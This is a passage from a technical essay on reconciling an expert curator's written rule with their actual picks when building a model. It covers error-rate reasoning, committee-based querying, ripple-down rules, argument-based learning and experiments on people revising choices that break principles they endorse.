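| Right | Right | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The sources disagree in the two middle rows, which have a total probability of 0.26. The rule is right in 0.18 of that, so the probability that it is right about a disputed pair is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. If the error rates are swapped, the probability is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. The better bet therefore depends on the assumed error rates, even when the sentence, the picks and the disputed pair stay the same.

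Comparing the two models can't establish the error rates of the curator's rule and choices, because an error here is a departure from the curator's intent, and a test on held-out picks measures only departures from the picks. Someone who treats statements as intent has already assumed that the rule is always right, while treating choices as intent means assuming that they are right apart from slips, and so that the rule is wrong whenever the two persistently disagree.

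Average error rates can mislead even if the developer estimates them well. Suppose one pair in ten depends on the authors' records, and the second curator's rule is wrong about all of those pairs and right about all the others. Its overall error rate is 10%, as in the calculation, but it is wrong in every dispute about records. The two sources' errors then depend heavily on the type of case, so the figure of 0.69 doesn't apply.

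It is also easy to count the same evidence many times. Suppose ten picks all depend on whether fame should count, and all ten contradict the rule. If each pick had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the probability that the rule is right would fall from 0.69 to less than one in 100,000. But if a single bias causes all ten, they are right or wrong together, and the probability stays at 0.69. Repeated picks are good evidence that the curator has a lasting preference for famous authors, but almost no evidence about whether the curator would endorse that preference.

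### Evidence that could separate the two curators

The developer needs cases in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and stays in against Bob. She may be doing so because she wants his money and expects to win, or because she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and infers from his confidence that his hand is even better. Armstrong and Mindermann note that her behaviour in other circumstances, such as when she knows Bob's cards, would show which motive she had, although interpreting that behaviour would again require assumptions about people.

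For the curator, the developer can extend the earlier test with hidden names by adding a version that shows the authors' records instead.

| What the curator sees besides evidence and novelty | First curator picks | Second curator picks |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' names | B | B |
| Nothing else | A | A |
| Authors' records, without names | A | B |

Hiding the names shows that they affect the picks, but it changes both curators' picks in the same way, so only the third version distinguishes the two curators. A long record may hint at who the author is, so pairs in which a famous author has a poor record and an unknown author has a good one would provide a second check.

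The developer can also check whether well-known authors' results hold up better than other authors' results with the same evidence score. If they don't, the second curator is relying on a bad sign and would have a reason to stop. That finding would change what a well-informed curator would want, but it wouldn't show which curator the developer is dealing with, because a person can sincerely believe in a sign that doesn't work.

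Beshears and colleagues report that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee makes a person about a third less likely to pay it again the next month. They therefore give more weight to choices people make after learning from the results. The curator's early picks deserve less trust if the preference for famous authors fades after a year of feedback on which articles held up, and more if it lasts and the feedback shows that fame was a useful sign.

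This evidence can justify trusting one source more than the other for a particular type of case, which is what the developer needs when the dispute is about fame. It does not give an exact error rate.

### Asking people what they meant

If the developer asks the curator to explain the conflict, the answer may be ambiguous. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee designing the allocation rules. They said which features of a patient should count, chose one patient from each of three pairs while explaining their reasons, and then rated how well five strategies described their decisions. The strategies included going with their gut and adding up weighted features.

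Keswani and colleagues report, as a limitation of their method, that in many cases participants confused the strategy they had used with the policy they would recommend. They don't report how many people did this. Their instructions may have encouraged it, because participants had to keep in mind while making decisions that they were also recommending a policy. A developer who asks an expert "What is your rule?" creates the same ambiguity. The rule "fame not at all" is false as a description of either curator's past picks, but as a recommendation it is right for the first curator and incomplete for the second.

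The interviews include people who resemble each curator. One participant, P13, said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but then used those hours as a sign of the patients' quality of life when comparing two of them, much as the second curator uses fame as a sign of reliability. Other participants felt uneasy about relying on features they thought they were biased towards. For example, some suspected that being parents had made them favour patients with dependents, and they hoped an AI would be more objective. A model trained on their choices would reproduce that bias.

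P13 was one of four participants who changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining their reasons. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people were still forming their preferences during the interview, which supports the view that some intent isn't settled in advance. But P13 may instead have held a stable view about quality of life and only then noticed how work hours were related to it, and three comparisons per person are too few to tell which explanation is right.

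The developer can reduce the confusion by asking "How have you been choosing?" and "How should the list be chosen?" as separate questions. Asking about particular cases also helps, since Keswani and colleagues learned more from participants' reasons for individual decisions than from their descriptions of a general strategy.

### Keeping both readings open

Until the evidence settles the conflict, the model can act on the points where the sources agree and avoid committing itself on the rest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed methods for doing this with two conflicting reward functions. Instead of choosing one or taking an average, they keep a range of candidate reward functions, and they set out four properties that the range should ideally have:

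- It includes combinations that take some features' weights from one source and some from the other.
- It includes trade-offs between the two sources' trade-offs.
- If both sources recommend the same behaviour, so do most of the candidates.
- The behaviour that each source recommends appears about equally often.

The curator's two formulas differ only in the weight on fame, which is 0 in one and 5 in the other, so the second property requires every weight in between. A beats B if the weight is below 3, so if all weights from 0 to 5 are equally likely, A has a 60% chance of being the right pick. When the two formulas agree on a pair, it is safe to decide immediately, because every weight in between gives the same answer.

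The main method of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, works with behaviour rather than weights. It simulates an agent following each reward function and mixes the two sets of behaviour in some proportion. It then finds a single reward function that would explain the mixture, and repeats this with other proportions. They prove that, under the method's assumptions, following any of the resulting reward functions is at least as good as following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, but it holds even when nobody knows which original is worse.

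They tested the method in a simple simulated kitchen, where a robot could turn flour either into pasta or into dough, and then turn the dough into cake or avocado toast. One reward function strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. If one of the two is right about the best dish, the robot should make dough and then wait, and the main method generally led it to do so. But if each is wrong about its favourite, pasta is best, and making dough would use up the flour needed for it. A more cautious variant, which mixes the sources feature by feature, allowed for this possibility, so the robot left the flour alone and got less done.

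A developer could do the same with the reading list by getting permission to reprint both A and B before asking the curator to choose. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected their methods to help a machine decide what to ask, but they didn't test this. The decisions in their kitchen example were also far simpler than most real ones.

Mixing two formulas also can't recover something that both leave out. The second curator wants 2E + N + 5R, and no combination of 2E + N and 2E + N + 5F contains R. The method in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) comes closer to what this curator needs, because it estimates a person's preferences, false beliefs and biases together from a series of actions. It keeps several explanations when a few actions don't single out one. For this curator, it could assign one probability to a bias towards fame and another to a belief that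 famous authors are reliable. But it could include the second explanation only if the developer had thought of reliability or the curator had mentioned it.

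## Selecting and presenting disputed cases

Suppose the two models of the curator disagree on 200 of 2,000 new articles, and the curator has time to review only 50. The developer has to decide which 50 to show and how to present them. The presentation matters because a curator who can tell that a prediction came from the stated rule may defend it out of loyalty.

### Asking where a committee splits

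*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models, the committee, on the same answers and then asking about a case on which half of them predict yes and half predict no. Many settings of a model's weights usually fit the answers so far, and the algorithm draws each committee member at random from those settings. If the committee splits evenly on a case, about half of the settings predict each answer. The expert's answer then rules out about half of them, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can be expected to rule out.

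Suppose the developer knows the curator's weights on evidence and novelty, but knows only that the weight on fame is between 0 and 8. Articles A and B have the same score if the weight is 3, so the weight is below 3 if the curator picks A and above 3 if the curator picks B. A pair that ties at a weight of 4 would be better, because either answer halves the range. Ten questions that each halve the range leave it less than 0.01 wide. Ten pairs that tie at randomly chosen weights would leave it about 1.3 wide on average.

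For the simple models they studied, Seung and colleagues found that error falls exponentially with the number of questions chosen by committee, but only in inverse proportion to the number chosen at random. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that error also falls exponentially with a committee of two, provided the average information from each question stays above some minimum.

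The method of Seung and colleagues assumes that some setting of the weights matches the expert perfectly and that the expert never makes a mistake. A single mistake can permanently rule out the correct weights. The formulas in the committee also share the same form and features, so if those features are E, N and F, the formulas will never disagree because of an author's record of reliability.

### Asking where two views clash

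*Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2011) describes *co-testing*, a method that gives each model different information. For example, one model can identify course home pages from the words on a page, and another from the words in links that point to it. These are two *views* of the same page, and the method assumes that each view is enough to learn the task.

Co-testing trains one model per view on a few labelled cases and runs both on the unlabelled ones. If the models predict different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The program asks the expert about one such case, adds the answer to the training data and repeats the process. There are three ways to choose the case:

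- The naive version picks a disagreement at random.
- The aggressive version picks the disagreement on which the less confident model is most confident.
- The conservative version picks the disagreement on which the two models' confidence is most nearly equal.

Suppose the models make opposite predictions on two cases. They are 95% and 85% confident on the first, and both are 60% confident on the second. The aggressive version selects the first case to ask about, and the conservative version selects the second. Muslea and colleagues recommend the aggressive version when the data has little noise, because a confident mistake reveals a lot about the model that made it. In noisy data, the cases with the most confident disagreements may mostly be bad examples.

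In their tests, co-testing did better than earlier methods for choosing questions on tasks that included classifying web pages and removing advertisements.

### When one model comes from a stated rule

In query by committee and co-testing, every answer retrains all the models, so the disagreements tend to disappear. But a stated rule stays the same until the curator changes it. If the curator keeps picking famous authors, the choice-derived model predicts that preference more confidently, and the disagreements remain. So the developer can't wait for the two models to agree before stopping.

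Co-testing also treats the expert's label as correct. In a comparison of rules and choices, the label is itself in dispute, so the question put to the curator must allow a change to either the rule or the habit.

Confidence is also harder to compare. The choice-derived model gives a probability, the score 2E + N gives a lead in points, and an if-then rule may give neither. The developer can rank the disagreements once by each model's confidence, then look for cases near the top of both lists. Suppose article H leads article J by 12 points under the curator's rule, but J's author is 5 points more famous, which puts J ahead by 13 under the fitted formula. Both leads are large, so the curator's answer is better evidence about fame than another choice between A and B, where the leads are only 3 and 2 points. The developer should check the scores first, because an evidence score of 9 mistyped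 as 0 can also produce a large disagreement.

### Errors that both models share

The two models of the curator are less independent than co-testing assumes, because they usually use the same features and both depend on the same person. To find errors that both models make, the developer also has to ask the curator about cases where the models agree.

Suppose the curator must decide whether to list each of the 2,000 articles. The developer draws 30 of the 200 disagreements at random, along with 20 of the 1,800 articles on which the models agree.

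| Group | Articles | Reviewed | Curator's verdicts | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 200 | 30 | 21 for the choice-derived model, 9 for the rule-derived model | Rule-derived model wrong on 140, choice-derived model wrong on 60 |
| Models agree | 1,800 | 20 | 1 against both models | Both models wrong on 90 |

The estimated error rate is (140 + 90)/2,000, or 11.5%, for the rule-derived model and (60 + 90)/2,000, or 7.5%, for the choice-derived model. The 90 shared errors add 4.5 percentage points to each rate. If the developer had asked only about disagreements and assumed that the models were right whenever they agreed, the estimates would have been 7% and 3%.

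But one rejection in 20 is weak evidence. The usual 95% interval for the rejection rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the number of shared errors could be from 2 to nearly 450. If the curator had rejected none of the 20, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The rejection may also have been a mistake. A curator who gives the wrong answer 8% of the time would reject one or two correct predictions in 20 by accident, so the developer should ask about that article again.

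The difference between the models is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 7. This difference is more certain because shared errors affect both models equally. Its standard error, or typical sampling error, is 1.7 points. The standard error would be 4.4 points for 50 articles drawn at random from all 2,000, because only about five would be disagreements.

The 30–20 split estimates the rule-derived model's overall error rate no more precisely than a random draw would. Both give a standard error of about 4.5 points. Reviewing nine disagreements and 41 agreed articles would reduce the standard error to 3.4 points, but nine disagreements are too few to show which clauses are at fault. The best split depends on whether the developer mainly wants to measure the models' error rates or fix the models.

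These estimates also require random selection within each group. If the developer shows the 30 disagreements in which the models are most confident, the share of verdicts favoring the choice-derived model (21 of 30) may not hold for the other 170. It is safer to draw some disagreements at random for the estimate, choose others for diagnosis, and keep the two sets of results separate.

A low disagreement rate does not guarantee low error. Muslea and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the disagreement rate is an upper limit on each model's error if the two views are independent, or nearly so. In the curator's example, the models disagree on 10% of articles, but the rule-derived model's estimated error is 11.5%, above that limit. If the models' errors were independent at the estimated rates, both models would be wrong on fewer than 1% of articles, not 4.5%.

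*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two language models to judge whether AI tutors had been sycophantic. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases where the judges disagreed and a random 100 where they agreed. In ten of those 100, the researchers overturned the verdict because both judges had missed sycophancy. That 10% rate has a 95% interval of about 5% to 18%, which makes it much more useful than the curator's 1 in 20.

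A third model can help find errors that the two main models share. Muslea and colleagues sometimes add a weaker model, which can't learn the whole task, and ask about cases on which all three models give different answers. A developer could also use a third model to check cases on which the main models agree. For example, a language model that hasn't been given the curator's rule or picks might flag a retracted article that both formulas rank at the top. The developer should not add articles found this way to the random 20, because they would make the estimate too high.

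### Showing the cases to the expert

Once the developer has chosen the cases, the review can follow these steps:

1. Group the disagreements by the rule clause responsible. A program of if-then rules can record which clause produced each decision. With a weighted sum, the developer can change one clause at a time to match the choice-derived model and see which disagreements disappear. Giving fame a weight of 5 would remove every dispute between the curator's two formulas.
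2. Mix cases from all the groups with agreed cases and a few repeats, in random order. Ten famous authors in a row would show the curator what is at issue. The agreed cases also keep the curator from assuming that something is wrong with every article.
3. Ask for a fresh answer without showing either prediction or the earlier label. The curator should be able to answer "undecided", which can also save questions.
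4. Ask separately what the policy should be. "Which would you pick?" and "Which should the policy pick?" belong in different rounds, with the order of the rounds varied between cases.
5. Show the two predictions without saying which model made which. The developer should randomly vary which prediction comes first.
6. Return to the groups, show several cases from each together, and ask whether the clause, the labels or something else should change. The curator should give a reason.

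The curator's fresh answer is valuable because the curator can't give another one after seeing the predictions. If it matches the rule, the original label may have been a mistake. If it matches the label but changes after the curator sees the predictions, the developer should record both answers, since people may revise an answer to please the questioner or defend a choice they never made.

It is difficult to hide completely which model made a prediction. Lee and colleagues used neutral names for the models in the food-donation study, but a curator who has written "fame not at all" will recognise the source of a prediction that comes with that explanation. The developer can show the predictions first and the reasons afterwards, in the same format for both models. Fixed names such as "Model X" are useful when the curator has to choose between the models as a whole. For single cases, it is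 better to reassign the names each time, so that the curator doesn't start trusting X because it was right about earlier articles.

Grouping also prevents the developer from counting one problem many times. If 170 of the 200 disagreements come from the fame clause, a single decision about fame may settle most of them. A random draw could miss a clause that causes only four disagreements, but that clause could still matter a great deal, so the review needs at least a few cases from each group.

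### What can follow from a verdict

| Outcome | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule | The curator stands by the picks and rejects a clause | Give fame a weight of 1 |
| Change the label | The curator regards the earlier pick as a mistake | Replace B with A |
| Add an exception | The clause is right except for one kind of case | Exempt essays from the evidence requirement |
| Add a feature | The curator's reason depends on something nobody recorded | Score each author's record of reliability |
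| Mark as undecided | The curator can't choose, or keeps changing the answer | Send similar articles to the curator |
| Leave the conflict | The curator stands by both the rule and the pick | Keep both on record and state which one the program follows |

The developer should change only the labels that the curator has reconsidered.

Either the written rule or the curator can leave a case undecided. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how AI models apply moderation policies to images and text, experts label each case "decidable" or "underdetermined", depending on whether the written policy leads to a single decision. The curator may still find an underdetermined case easy to decide, and the rule then needs another clause.

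A conflict can remain even when the curator is certain. The curator may say that the policy should ignore fame, admit that they would pick B again tomorrow, and see no reason to change either the policy or the choice. The program still has to select an article. Whether it follows the stated policy or the curator's choices, a record of the conflict keeps the next developer from assuming that the two agree.

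When the curator does want to change the rule, several amendments may fit the disputed cases equally well. The developer could add a point for fame, use fame only to break ties, or count it only for the most celebrated authors. Webb and Wells, in *Recent progress in machine-expert collaboration for knowledge acquisition*, built a program that lists alternative rules covering the same examples and lets the expert choose. It also shows the examples a rule gets wrong. The expert can require the program to include or exclude a particular case, so an expert who struggles to word a correction can point to a case instead.

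### Adding exceptions: ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and colleagues developed *ripple-down rules* after struggling to maintain Garvan ES-1, a medical expert system that wrote comments on thyroid test results. Changing one of its rules could affect others in unexpected ways. With ripple-down rules, the expert leaves the old rule in place and attaches an exception to it. The exception can affect only cases that the old rule would otherwise have decided.

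Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, describe a rule that assigned diagnosis 11 to patients whose level of the hormone TSH was high and whose two other readings were low. After the program applied this rule to a new patient whose correct diagnosis was 15, it showed the expert that patient beside the earlier one who had prompted the rule. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences between the two patients. The expert chose the fact that the data marked only the new patient as "sick". The exception became "if sick, diagnosis 15", and the earlier patient kept diagnosis 11.

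The earlier patient is known as a *cornerstone case*. Richards (2009) explains the theory behind the comparison in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*. Compton and his colleague Bob Jansen argued that experts justify a conclusion in a particular context rather than explain how they reached it, so asking them what distinguishes two cases is better than asking for a general rule.

The curator could use the same method. Suppose the program leaves out an essay the curator wants on the list because its evidence score is 3. The developer shows the curator this essay beside the research article that first prompted the rule against weak evidence. The curator says that one is an essay and the other reports an experiment, so the developer adds an exception for essays to the rule. If the recorded features of the two are identical, the developer has to collect more information, add a feature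 or accept that the program can't distinguish them.

According to Gaines and Compton, rebuilding Garvan ES-1 in this form reduced about 650 rules to 550 simpler ones, and the pace of writing rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. Richards reports that in a later commercial system for pathology laboratories, an expert needed about a minute to add a rule, even when the system already had thousands.

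These figures show that the method is practical, but it assumes that the expert's latest verdict is correct. That verdict always overrides the old rule, so a mistake can become a permanent exception. In a comparison of rules and choices, the curator should see the case again and confirm the verdict before the developer adds an exception.

Recent systems use language models for some of this work. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes one design in which a language model drafts a rule from a failing case. A separate program tests the draft on other cases and reports which decisions would get better or worse, and a person decides whether to adopt it. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system that writes rules from examples, corrections and comments. The finished rules run without a language model, so experts can inspect the exact rules that will determine the next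 decision.

Some evidence suggests that such corrections carry over to new cases. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) simulated expert corrections to 299 answers, from which the system wrote 24 small programs. On 1,201 other questions, the share of answer tables that were entirely correct rose from 52.6% to 68.5%. However, the corrections came from an answer key, so they included no mistakes or changes of mind.

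Changing a rule can also make old labels out of date. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that moderates new posts by comparing them with a library of labelled cases. When the policy changes, a search finds the cases the change may affect, and moderators update the labels and reasons attached to those cases.

### Asking for reasons: argument-based learning

In *argument-based machine learning*, the expert justifies particular labels, and the learned rules must use those reasons. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with three invented loan applications. The bank approved Mrs Brown and Miss White, who are blond, and rejected Mr Grey, whose hair is grey. A rule that approves blond applicants fits all three decisions. If the bank manager adds that Mrs Brown got the loan "because she is rich", the program must find a rule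 for her case that includes wealth.

Justifying every label would take too long, so the program looks for the case that its current rules predict worst. In 2008, Možina, Guid and colleagues used this method to teach a program to recognise a "bad" bishop in chess, roughly one hemmed in by its own pawns (*Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*). Two strong players had judged the bishop in 200 positions. The program learned from 100 of these positions and was tested on the rest.

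The first difficult case was a bishop that the players considered not bad. They explained that the pawns did not seriously restrict its movement. No existing feature measured this, so the researchers added one. The program then found a counterexample, a bishop with plenty of movement that the players had called bad. When the researchers asked what distinguished the two, the players pointed to the number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, especially in the centre. The researchers added a second feature, and the resulting rule covered 39 training positions without error.

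After eight such cases, seven arguments and five new features, accuracy on the test positions rose from 72% to 95%. This is a large gain from little questioning, although the two players were also authors of the paper. Much of the gain may have come from the new features, which the players might not have thought to mention without seeing a counterexample. One explanation, about a bishop and queen threatening the king together, was too complicated to turn into a feature, so the program presented another counterexample.

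A developer can test the curator's reasons in the same way. If the curator says B deserves its place because "readers trust the author", the developer can look for a trusted author whom the curator rejected and ask what was different. The answer may reveal a missing condition, or show that trust was not the reason.

The chess players had to answer the question "Why is this bishop not bad?", which makes sense only if the label is right. The cases that a model predicts worst are the most likely to have a wrong label, and an expert can usually justify a wrong label. It is better to get a fresh verdict before asking for the reason. The developer should also finish the comparison before using the reasons for training.

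### Revising a written policy

In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), the cases serve to improve the wording of a policy. The process has three steps:

1. Policy experts label a small set of examples according to the written policy.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts examine the differences, ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, and clarify the policy where its wording was ambiguous.

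The experts repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this reduced the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

This procedure resembles a comparison of stated rules and labelled choices, but the experts are supposed to label according to the policy. If they do, their labels show how they interpret it but not whether they want something else. The process also concentrates on disagreements, so a mistake that GPT-4 and the experts share can go uncorrected in every round. If the experts keep rewording the policy to fit the same small set, agreement on that set will rise even if the new wording does no better on other examples. A final test needs new examples, including some on which the experts and the model agree.

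Researchers have since developed ways to find unclear wording before asking an expert about it. *CoPE* (2025) used a language model to reword a policy while trying to preserve its meaning, then compared the labels that the two versions produced. People settled the differences. If a label changes when only the wording has changed, the policy is probably ambiguous at that point, and the developer should fix the wording before treating the case as a conflict with the expert's choices.

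Language models' direct ratings of a policy's ambiguity are less reliable than a measure based on disagreements over cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested both on 20 policies that the researchers had designed to look clearer or vaguer than they were in use. The disagreement-based measure correctly ranked the ten policies that produced consensus as the least ambiguous. The models' direct ratings put the 20 policies in nearly the reverse order.

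He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, compared ways of using an expert's time once the unclear cases are known. Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook for labelling tutors' remarks. The researchers took its earliest version and had six language models apply it to 6,595 remarks. They measured disagreement on each remark by

D = −Σ p<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>c</sub> / log<sub>2</sub> n

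where p<sub>c</sub> is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all six models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. An even split between two labels gives 0.39.

Experts then helped improve the codebook in one of three ways. They edited revisions that a language model had proposed, answered its general questions about unclear rules, or labelled disputed remarks and explained their labels. A language model turned the answers and explanations into new instructions. With the codebook based on labels and explanations, the language models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time. The best version based on general questions reached 60.5%, and the codebook from the six-month process reached 57.8%.

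The result suggests that an expert's time is better spent explaining decisions on particular cases than answering general questions, as the designers of ripple-down rules and argument-based learning also believed. It doesn't show that a few hours can replace six months of discussion, because that discussion produced the labels used in the test. The six-month codebook may also have worked better for the experts who wrote it than for language models.

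All six models used the same codebook, so their disagreements could show where it was unclear but not where it was clear and wrong.

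## What people change when shown a conflict

There is little direct evidence on what experts do when a developer returns a disputed case to them. The closest evidence comes from experimental economics, where researchers have asked people which principles they want to follow, found where their choices break those principles, and let them decide what to change.

### Wanting a rule and breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran such an experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Participants chose between lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. The principles were six rules that economists use to define rational choice.

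One of these rules is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. A person who picks one lottery out of three should pick it again if one of the other two is removed. Suppose the black lottery gives a 20% chance of $10, the grey one a 40% chance of $6, and the white one a 20% chance of $7. Someone who picks black out of all three, but grey when white is missing, breaks the rule. White is worse than black because it offers the same chance of a smaller prize, but it can make black look good by comparison.

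The experiment had three stages:

1. Subjects saw each rule as a diagram, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. They said whether they wanted the rule to choose for them or preferred to choose for themselves. The answer could affect their pay. If a subject had accepted the rule above and picked black out of three, a program would then pick black over grey on the subject's behalf.
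2. Subjects made 33 lottery choices, based on earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules.
3. Whenever a subject's choices broke a rule that the subject had accepted, a screen showed the rule and the choices side by side. The subject could give up the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything alone.

The first stage also included six control rules, each the opposite of a standard rule. Under the control for irrelevant alternatives, a subject who picked black from three options would get grey when the options were only black and grey. Subjects accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the controls about 10% of the time. If they had gone along with any rule they were offered, or wanted to avoid the work of choosing, they would have accepted the controls too. But the controls were deliberately absurd, so the gap doesn't show how strongly anyone believed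 in the standard rules.

Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Subjects broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the rules they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that chance could explain.

In 47% of the 468 violations of accepted rules, subjects changed their choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

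| Rule | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices to fit (%) | Gave up the rule (%) | Left the conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | The pick out of three stays the pick when a rejected option disappears | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Transitivity | If P beats Q and Q beats R, then P beats R | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
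| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change the pick | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both options share doesn't change the pick | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency | The same pair gets the same pick next time | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| All six controls | The opposite of the rules above | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

The overall figure of 47% depends on the mix of questions, because dominance and independence account for 290 of the 468 violations. Weighting the six rules equally would raise it to 57%. Violations of consistency may be just label noise, so it is unsurprising that nobody gave up that rule, and this result is weak evidence about lasting differences between a principle and a person's choices.

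Some subjects may have left conflicts alone because they were tired. Subjects left conflicts alone in 31% of their first reviews for a rule and 40% of their last, although that difference could be chance. In another version, where declining a rule cost $1 and people had more conflicts to review, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

### What survived the replication

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data one rule at a time and kept people with many violations from counting more than others. They tested whether subjects were more likely to change their choices to fit each standard rule than to fit its control. The difference was significant for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They found no evidence that people treated violations of the other four as mistakes.

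The test had little power to detect a difference for two of those four rules, consistency and branch independence. Subjects changed their choices in 79% of consistency violations, the highest rate for any rule, but there were only seven violations of the control for consistency to compare them with. Branch independence had 22 violations and its control had eight.

The results for dominance and independence are more informative. Subjects changed their choices to fit dominance in 29% of violations and to fit its absurd opposite in 44%, though they violated the opposite only 16 times. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's larger online study of independence, with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, the same rate as for its control.

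Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only irrelevant alternatives, one of the two best-supported rules. The main result held up. On average, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the control. Both figures were lower than in the original laboratory data, where they were 71% and 17%.

The online participants may not have understood the task well. While 78% accepted the standard rule, 51% accepted its control, which would have given them the option they had just rejected.

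### Retirement plans in two formats

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical investments for retirement. The students saw the same plans in several formats. One format showed chance events one after another, and another listed only the final outcomes and their overall probabilities. A 50% chance of reaching a gamble that pays off half the time is a 25% chance overall, so the format shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about the outcomes. But it affected the students' choices. In one example, 25% of students picked a plan in the step-by-step format, and 43% picked the same plan when they saw the overall probabilities.

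The researchers then showed students pairs of their own answers and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. About half the pairs were already consistent, which helped check whether the question itself made students change their answers. The 237 students who took part in a second session, two to four weeks later, made inconsistent pairs consistent 46% of the time but changed consistent pairs only 1.9% of the time.

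Students said they had revised a choice because it was a mistake in 46% of cases, and because answering the questions had changed what they wanted in another 38%. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the underlying principle, but a developer should treat them separately. A curator who admits a mistake is describing what they wanted all along, but if the curator's wishes have changed, the revision is a new instruction and the old picks may have been right at the time.

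Students who kept an inconsistency usually had a reason too. In 57% of these cases they said the situations really were different, and in 25% they said some options were equally good.

The second session tested whether reconsideration moved students towards a settled preference or only made their choices more consistent with each other. Students' choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time before any reconsideration and 72.2% afterwards, a small but statistically reliable increase. Most students saw different sums of money in the two sessions, which would lower agreement, but the increase was similar for those who saw the same sums (from 72.5% to 77.7%). Reconsideration seems to have brought students slightly closer to a stable view and made their choices within each session much more consistent, with inconsistencies falling from 22.4% of the possible number to 8.4%.

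Students did not get better at following one principle, that a safe option someone has already turned down should not affect what they choose later. They broke it 13.9% of the time at the beginning and 14.2% at the end, so some of them may really have thought that the rejected option mattered.

### Who gets counted

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They suspected that absurd control rules had made the standard ones look good, so they left the controls out, and they called the rules "choice assistants". Their 237 subjects in Bonn reviewed all their choices related to a rule at once, including those that already followed it. The lotteries also gave people a reason to break the rules:

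| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. L1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and L2 gives 38%, so dominance requires choosing L1. But anyone who picks L1 gets nothing if the outcome falls in the last column, and knows L2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret could choose L2 deliberately.

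Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 violations that fit either definition, 70% were intentional.

Herweg and colleagues' results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's largely because the two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck let their Ohio subjects revise a violation only if they had accepted the rule at the start. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never wanted to follow the rule, then repeated the analysis without them.

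| Rule | Intentional, everyone (%) | Intentional, only people who first accepted the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45 | 13 |
| Transitivity | 73 | 43 |
| Treating lotteries with the same prizes and odds alike | 75 | 45 |
| Branch independence | 91 | 63 |

The right-hand column is closer to the curator's position, because someone who has written a rule has presumably accepted it. In that column, mistakes clearly outnumber intentional violations only for dominance. The label "intentional" is also applied loosely, since a subject who declined a rule without understanding it and then changed nothing would get the same label as one who had thought carefully about regret.

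The display also had a large effect. In the main experiment, 52% of subjects violated dominance at least once. When another 112 people saw plain lists of prizes and probabilities, nobody did. The plain lists made the better lottery easier to spot, but they also hid the outcomes that someone might regret, so this result fits both explanations.

### Arguments that did not persuade

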